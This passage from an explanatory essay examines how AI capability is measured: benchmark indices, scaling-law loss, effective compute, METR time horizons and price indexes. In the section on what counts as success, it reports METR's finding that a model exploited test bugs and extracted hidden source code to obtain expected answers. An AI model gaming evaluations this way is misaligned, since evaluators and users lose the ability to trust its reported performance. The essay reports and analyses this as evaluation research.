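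Lewis is more worried that benchmarks and models develop together, since designers build benchmarks to tell apart the models of the day. If progress is slowing but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, models will pass through the new benchmarks as quickly as the old ones, and progress may look steady. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, but Lewis points out that they can do so only if the curves of all benchmarks have the same shape, which he doubts. Without that assumption, he notes, only Mokken's ordinal scale is left.

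His figures partly support this. Benchmarks released from 2024 on discriminate between models about one and a half times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. Lewis suspects that the newer tests suit the newer models and so exaggerate their gains, which would be a reason to compress the recent part of the scale. Lord found a similar pattern in school tests and removed it with a transformation that would stretch the recent part if applied here. We can't tell from the slopes which correction is right, because a curve may be steep either because the test separates models sharply or because the scale's units are too large in that range.

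The essay would be more convincing if it refitted the index under several plausible shapes to see which trends change and by how much. The roughly straight line that Ho and colleagues found may remain under many of them. Claims about small changes in speed are less likely to hold, and forecasters most want an interval scale for those claims.

Lewis also argues that success with Rasch's model would not be enough. Researchers would then have a proper scale for the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but these odds need not be proportional to anything else people mean by capability. A translation program that improves from 90 to 99 percent of sentences correct has multiplied its odds of a correct translation by 11. A tourist might hardly notice the improvement, but a court might be able to use the program for the first time.

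Epoch AI accepts part of this, warning in its FAQ that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a model that gained ten points could complete tasks about four times as long.

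## Training loss and effective compute

Every index built from benchmark scores depends on which tasks the benchmark designers included. Language models also have a score that comes from training itself. Developers train these models to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, its *surprise* is −ln p. The *training loss* is the average surprise per token. The surprise is 0 for a token with a probability of 100 percent, 0.69 for 50 percent, and 4.61 for 1 percent.

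Loss measures errors in predicting text on a ratio scale, so a loss of 2 is half a loss of 4. It has a true zero, which is perfect prediction, while an IQ score or an index value does not. Taking logarithms to base 2 instead of base e only changes the unit. The difficulty is in converting these errors into a measure of intelligence.

### The scaling law and its floor

No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a *scaling law* to their losses:

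L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*.

The compute for a training run, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which makes the exponent −0.155. Since 10^(−0.155) is 0.70, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

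This fit, named after the team's model Chinchilla, is now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and found that the law described them poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit raises E from 1.69 to 1.82 and implies that ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent.

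Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and the reducible loss starts at 1. The original fit gives these results:

| Year | Compute | Loss | Fall during the year | ln of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.69 | | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.30 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.17 | 0.13 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.06 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

Across the five models, compute grows exponentially, loss falls more and more slowly, and the logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line. All three measures rank the models in the same order. A developer who wanted a measure of quality that grows exponentially could use the reciprocal of the reducible loss, which grows by 28 percent a year.

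The values in the last column follow a straight line only if we subtract the right floor. The next table subtracts three different floors from the same five losses and shows how much of the remainder disappears each year.

| Floor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 1.69 (original fit) | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.82 (corrected fit) | 25% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

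In percentage terms, improvement slows down with no floor, stays constant with the original one and speeds up with the corrected one. (The corrected law also has different exponents and would predict somewhat different losses, so the table isolates the effect of moving the floor.)

Uncertainty in the floor, E, matters most when a model's loss is close to it. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate of E a standard error of 0.03. This hardly affects a reducible loss of 1, but a reducible loss of 0.06 could easily be 0.03 or 0.09. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at very large scales the irreducible term dominates the law, so all ways of dividing up the compute become about equally good. E also depends on the text, since some kinds of writing are more predictable than others.

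Developers usually fit scaling laws to small training runs and extrapolate to large ones, which adds to the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for laws that fit each set at least as well as the one found by the standard method. When these laws were extended to about 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in a simulated example, the estimates from two laws within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

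### From loss to ability

Even if we knew E exactly, we could not infer from a fall in loss how much ability a model had gained. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens includes ten one-token answers to sums. If a model becomes good at arithmetic and its probability for each correct answer rises from 10 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by 0.022. The loss falls just as much if the model gets no better at sums but becomes very slightly better at predicting ordinary prose, so that its probability for each remaining token rises by about 2 percent, for example from 50 to 51.1 percent.

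*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on how task performance varies with loss. It found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other patterns from the literature. On some tasks performance jumps suddenly as models grow, on others it gets worse, and on a few it gets worse before it gets better. Where performance gets worse, loss doesn't rank the models correctly for that task. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss of models trained on chemical data fell steadily with more data and larger models, but in some settings it failed to predict how well they did on later tasks.

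Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work from 2025 in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenization. This is good evidence that loss can rank models trained on the same data, but it does not show that equal falls in loss are equal gains in ability, because the relationship could be nonlinear.

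To predict accuracy on a task from loss, researchers often assume a logistic curve, the same link function used in item response theory. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises this approach as too rigid because it also assumes that average loss contains all the information needed to predict accuracy on every task.

However, developers often change their training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with equal compute on different data can perform differently on the same tasks. Loss is therefore of limited use for comparing developers or tracking one developer over many years.

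### Effective compute

Many forecasters prefer to measure progress by computation. One can count the arithmetic operations in a training run and add them to those in another, and a count of zero means no computation. But a raw count leaves out improvements in algorithms. *Effective compute* includes them by multiplying physical compute by the algorithms' efficiency relative to a reference algorithm. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third as many operations as the reference, each of its operations counts as three. If a developer's physical compute grows fivefold in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

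Hernandez and Brown made early use of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which combined growth in computing with gains in efficiency on a single graph. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

By this definition, efficiency does not depend on how we label levels of ability. We only need to identify two equally good models and compare their compute. But researchers seldom have two such models that differ only in their algorithms, so they have to make further assumptions.

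*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Anson Ho, uses an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data in the Chinchilla formula. For a model and dataset of a given size, both quantities grow by a fixed percentage each year. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The formula assumes that efficiency grows exponentially, so it can estimate the growth rate but can't test whether the rate was constant.

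Ho and colleagues used their capability index instead, assuming that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models. It was estimated within families because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The estimated b for the best models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

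The exponential makes this result very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold. The third gave 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. They also depend on the spacing of the index, because stretching part of the scale would bend the straight line that k describes.

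The highest estimate below comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team studied models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that used compute most efficiently. Its estimate includes gains from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training to predict text.

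| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Equal values on the capability index | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

If physical compute grows fivefold a year for three years, effective compute grows about 3,400-fold using the lowest of the three central figures and 27 million-fold using MIRI's upper figure.

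These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that better algorithms may cut the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new abilities possible. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress. It also doesn't account for the fact that more parallel chips can't always replace faster ones, because some operations must be done one after another.

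The data are also a problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that better training data, not better algorithms, may account for most of the measured gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, finds three sources that agree on gains of three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one source is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the price of running models.

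### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a single multiplier, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together yielded only 7.9-fold.

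Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. By extrapolating to the compute that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² operations), they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, compared with the 22,000 times estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale, made up 88 percent of their total (measured in logarithms).

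The size of a gain therefore depends on where one measures it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* had reported a similar effect in image recognition. Algorithmic improvements look minor when the target is easy, but they seem to account for almost all of the progress when it is hard, because an early algorithm might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target.

The growth rate also depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old algorithm and as C^(−q) with a new one, where q is larger. To match the new algorithm's loss at compute C, the old algorithm needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). If q is 1.35 times p, a tenfold increase in the new algorithm's compute counts as a 22-fold increase in effective compute when the old algorithm is the reference. Changing the reference therefore raises effective compute to a power, so exponential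 growth remains exponential but its rate changes.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use only part of the network for each token. As developers train them with increasing compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so their efficiency by that measure doesn't grow. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year in LSTM units and 4.1-fold in units of ordinary transformers.

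The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. But effective compute would still depend on the reference algorithm as long as the advantage of one algorithm over another changes with scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it might, but say they lacked the data to test this. A series of AI models has no single growth rate of effective compute until somebody specifies the reference algorithm and the scale.

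### Efficiency and capability

Sceptics can accept any of these growth rates and still object that effective compute measures an input. It is the compute that the reference algorithm would need to match a model, much as Good's figures for the lizard and Newton were costs of construction. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope on which ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, close to the gap between GPT-4 and the later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result does not imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ten times as intelligent as GPT-4.

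Economists who model self-improvement reply that their models need only the amount of AI labour, which is available compute multiplied by efficiency. If developers halve the compute each copy of an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Ord regards the resulting "efficiency explosion" as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

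This is a good reply for work that more workers of the same quality can speed up, but some research may require better workers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks.

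Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" to mean the research labour that a stock of chips supplies when running trained models. A training method that requires less computation increases effective compute in the earlier sense, but it does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to run the finished model.

In Tadepalli's model, neither capability nor efficiency can sustain an explosion alone. Suppose AI can do 90 of 100 equally large research tasks, and all 100 must be done in fixed proportions. People can then concentrate on the remaining ten, so research can speed up at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI are running. Tadepalli's central assumption lets more work on some tasks partly make up for less on others, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

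With fixed compute and human staff, progress can keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both efficiency and the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the limit. Both values exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45 percent of the variation in whether an explosion occurred.

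These conditions avoid the need for a scale of intelligence. Tadepalli's underlying level of technology has "no natural units", but the test compares growth rates of research staff, output per unit of compute, and the share of tasks left to people, all of which have true zeros. However, the share of tasks that AI can do cannot exceed 100 percent, so it can't show how far a machine surpasses people. If an AI system became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency, because within each task the model treats better work as equivalent to work done with fewer resources.

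Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks from which to calculate the share that AI can do. Tadepalli infers the growth of that share from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

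## The length of task an AI system can complete

Those lengths come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed METR's method, which rates AI systems by the tasks they can finish and rates the tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. The result is a length of time, so it has a true zero and a familiar unit.

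Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

Professionals with about five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task's length is one hour.

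Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is the slope of the curve, and h is the *time horizon*. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. The formula also implies that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. For a system with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86, it gives:

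| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

By this method, GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a new, larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR 2026).

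METR uses the same curve as item response theory, but measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it instead of estimating it from the AI systems' results. Because an hour has a fixed length, this removes some of the freedom to stretch the scale that made the intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index doubtful.

### Minutes and ability

Minutes form a ratio scale, so a time horizon can have a growth rate. However, it may be a different growth rate from that of the ability behind it. The time people need may rise exponentially with difficulty. Suppose a person with ability a needs

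t = e^(d − a)

minutes for a task of difficulty d. An AI system with horizon h then has an even chance on tasks of difficulty ln h + a, where a is the ability of the people who set the times. Doubling the horizon always adds ln 2, or 0.69, to that difficulty, whether the horizon rises from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals would therefore mean steady progress in the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do.

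Studies of human response times give this argument some support. The times people take, on anything from simple reactions to whole tests, tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Psychologists therefore often model differences between people, and between tasks, as factors that multiply the time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) also modelled each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal error. The model fitted METR's data reasonably well, and 80 percent of attempts came within about a factor of three of the true length.

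But lognormal times don't show that ability is the logarithm of time. Incomes are roughly lognormal too, and someone whose income doubles still gets twice as much money. A model fitted only to times estimates how fast people work, which may differ from how able they are. The evidence makes the logarithm a natural scale for working time, but using it as the scale of ability requires a further assumption.

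Results from AI systems are a more direct test because they show how much harder longer tasks are for machines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR assumed that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that difficulty never falls as that time rises. Their fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

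Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score, which they convert into minutes in a separate step. Before the conversion, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, so it is nearly a chart of these scores with the axis labelled in minutes. Like other scores from Rasch's model, they don't determine whether the scores or their exponentials better represent ability.

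The choice greatly affects the size of each advance. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's horizons for five well-known systems. The last two columns below compare each system's horizon with that of the system before it.

| System | Time horizon | Minutes gained | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
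| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 |

The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is the largest in minutes and the smallest in doublings.

Comparing two successive versions of Claude makes minutes look even less plausible as a measure of ability. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

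The example is weaker than it looks, although few people would accept that conclusion. Any quantity that more than doubles between versions increases by more than its earlier value. Nobody finds this absurd when a chip has three times as many transistors as its predecessor, because transistors can be counted. The example therefore persuades only people who already think Opus 4.6 was a modest improvement.

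The gain also depends on a handful of tasks. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed near 293 minutes, the gain shrinks to about 140 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.5's horizon. METR traced nearly all of the difference to a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. A steady doubling trend would still produce such leaps eventually, so the general question remains even if this example fails.

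### How often the system must succeed

An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, and a stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. Ord proposed a simple model of the relationship in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes a *constant hazard*, meaning that the system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. The chance of finishing then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length T, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

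chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

The 50 percent horizon is T. Setting the chance to 80 percent gives

t = T · log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32T

so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent one. By the same calculation, the 90 percent horizon is about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

If this model were correct, there would be a good reason to prefer minutes to their logarithm. Doubling the horizon would mean halving the rate of failure per minute of work, and one system's horizon would be the same multiple of another's at every success rate. (A system that never failed would have an infinite horizon.)

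The measured gap is wider than the model predicts. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR's note on modelling assumptions, except the first 80 percent value, which was calculated from the note's corrected value.

| Source | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | T | 0.32T | 3.1 |
| Kwa and colleagues, models to 2025 | | | 4 to 6 |
| Opus 4.6, standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
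| Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon on the whole set is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio is 4.5, even though the hazard is constant within each type of task. Errors in task lengths have a similar effect, and correcting for them lowers the ratio for Opus 4.6.

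Repeated attempts also suggest that failure depends more on the task than on bad luck. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts at the same task were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60 percent of the time. The actual figure was 83 percent. Each system reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails at others, and the length of a task only partly predicts which.

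The ratio between the two horizons differs from system to system, so the measured size of an advance depends on which horizon is used. From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of about 2.5, but the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.4. The choice matters less over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same growth rate at 50 and 80 percent for models released between 2019 and 2025.

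The fitted curve can give a better performance a lower score. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve less steep, and it crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length. The 50 percent horizon may therefore rank two systems incorrectly near the upper end of the task set, where there are few long tasks to correct the curve.

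### Whose minutes, and which tasks

The length of a task also depends on who is doing it. When METR had people repair problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

Contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, depending on the task, and this variation can change the measured growth rate. If the factor tended to be larger for long tasks, a system's horizon would grow faster in contractor time than in maintainer time. If the factor were the same for every task, all horizons would be multiplied by it and growth rates would stay the same.

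METR counts only successful human attempts. In the original study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks in the current set, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. It calculates that 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks recorded as very long are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be recorded among the longest. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

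METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty. The current set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Lee reports that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR researcher David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Unlike much real work, all of the original tasks can be marked automatically. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as an environment that changes while the system is working. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This suggests that changing the mix of tasks would affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate, at least within the range METR tested.

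*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

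OpenAI's figures for its own research give a much shorter horizon. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its AI agents in October was 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. This puts the 50 percent horizon at roughly two hours. The type of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. (These two types of task may also differ in length.)

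Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. The gap may be partly because the two sets of estimates are for different people. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know its code, and outsiders would take 5 to 18 times as long, then two hours at OpenAI correspond to between 10 and 36 hours on METR's scale, which is not far from a working week. A constant factor would not explain Naam's other finding, that the horizon at OpenAI has grown more slowly than METR's trend.

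Even with the same tasks and the same human times, the result depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported three estimates of the 50 percent horizon:

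| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure what work a user could hand over. But a model that finds the hidden answer may also have been able to solve the task without cheating, so the lowest estimate could understate its ability.

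### Time as the price of labour

One can defend minutes as a measure even if ability is not proportional to them, because employers pay for labour by the hour. A two-hour job costs twice as much in wages as a one-hour job, however their difficulties compare. On this view, when the horizon doubles, AI can take over jobs worth twice as much.

This is a good reason to prefer minutes to their logarithm when pricing a single job. But the amount of work AI can do need not double when task length does, because an employer can also hand over two one-hour jobs instead of one two-hour job. That amount depends on how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this division from several sources, including a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and fits a power law to tasks longer than four hours. Under a power law, each doubling of task length reduces the share of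 hours spent on longer tasks by the same proportion.

Suppose half of all working hours go into tasks longer than four hours, and each doubling of task length reduces that share by a fifth. If AI could do every task up to its horizon, a rise in the horizon from four hours to eight would increase the share of work it can do from 50 to 60 percent. The next two doublings would increase it to 68 percent and then to about 74 percent. In this example, the horizon grows exponentially, but each doubling adds less to the share of work AI can do.

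METR has also tried measuring AI directly in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper than the human below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about three hours on METR's software tasks, but it made no real progress in the contest. Because its expenditure horizon is zero, a later model's gain over it can be stated in dollars but not as a percentage, so no growth rate can be calculated from it.

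## Economic output and prices as measures of capability

METR's expenditure horizon measures a single contest in dollars. Economists can extend the idea to everything AI systems do by adding up what buyers pay for it. Money has a true zero, so output in dollars can have a growth rate. Prices can also combine different abilities. The machine that checked proofs and folded shirts had no single growth rate because nothing determined how many shirts a proof was worth. If customers pay $3 for a checked proof and $1 for a folded shirt, a proof counts as three shirts. People also care directly about income and output, but seldom about benchmark points.

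These weights come from the market, though, and they change as machines improve.

### The index-number problem

Suppose a town spends all its money on haircuts and translation. Over ten years, AI cuts the price of a translated page from $10 to 10 cents, and people order a hundred times as many pages.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 90 at $10 | 90 at $10 |
| Translated pages | 10 at $10 | 1,000 at $0.10 |
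| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Spending has not changed, although the town clearly gets more for its money. Economists measure real output by valuing the quantities from both years at the same prices, and the result depends on which year's prices they use.

| Prices used | Output in year 0 | Output in year 10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1,000 | $10,900 | 990% |
| Year 10 | $901 | $1,000 | 11% |

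Measured growth in output depends on which period's prices are used, which economists call the *index-number problem*. Suppose the price of translation falls from $10 to $0.10 a page and orders rise from 10 pages to 1,000. At the old prices, translation dominates the total, even though nobody would have ordered 1,000 pages at $10 each. At the new prices, the extra 990 pages are worth only $99.

One compromise, the Fisher index, is the geometric mean of the two results and gives growth of 248 percent. American statisticians calculate a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply these indexes together to get a *chained* index. If the price and quantity of translation change at a steady rate over the ten years, the chained index shows growth of about 60 percent.

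Over short periods, a chained index grows at roughly the average of all goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Translation grows by 58 percent a year in this example, but it accounts for a tenth of the town's spending, so it adds about 5 percent a year to output. If its share were 1 percent, it would add about half a percent. An ability can therefore lose weight in the total because machines have made it cheap. The price of a translated page reflects what buyers would pay for one more, which may be very little once they have plenty, no matter how much they would miss translation if it disappeared.

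### The price of light

The town's statisticians could assume that a translated page remained the same product, but most products change in quality, and sometimes a new one does an old job far better. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, studied how this affects the measured price of artificial light. He estimated how efficiently people had produced light since Babylonian times and used the results to build a price index for light, rather than for the lamps and fuel that produce it.

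Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated growth in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. They had therefore understated growth in the output of light by the same factor. This is an error of almost 4 percent a year over about 190 years.

Nordhaus could correct the error because light has a physical unit, so the same instrument can measure a candle and a bulb. The same correction for AI requires a unit of capability, but the lack of such a unit was the reason for using money as the measure.

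*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tried to adjust AI prices for quality with a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores using a form of item response theory. The data cover text and code models that developers sell to other businesses by the token. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 percent a year, but new models launched at about the same price as the weaker models they surpassed. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval 10 to 59 percent).

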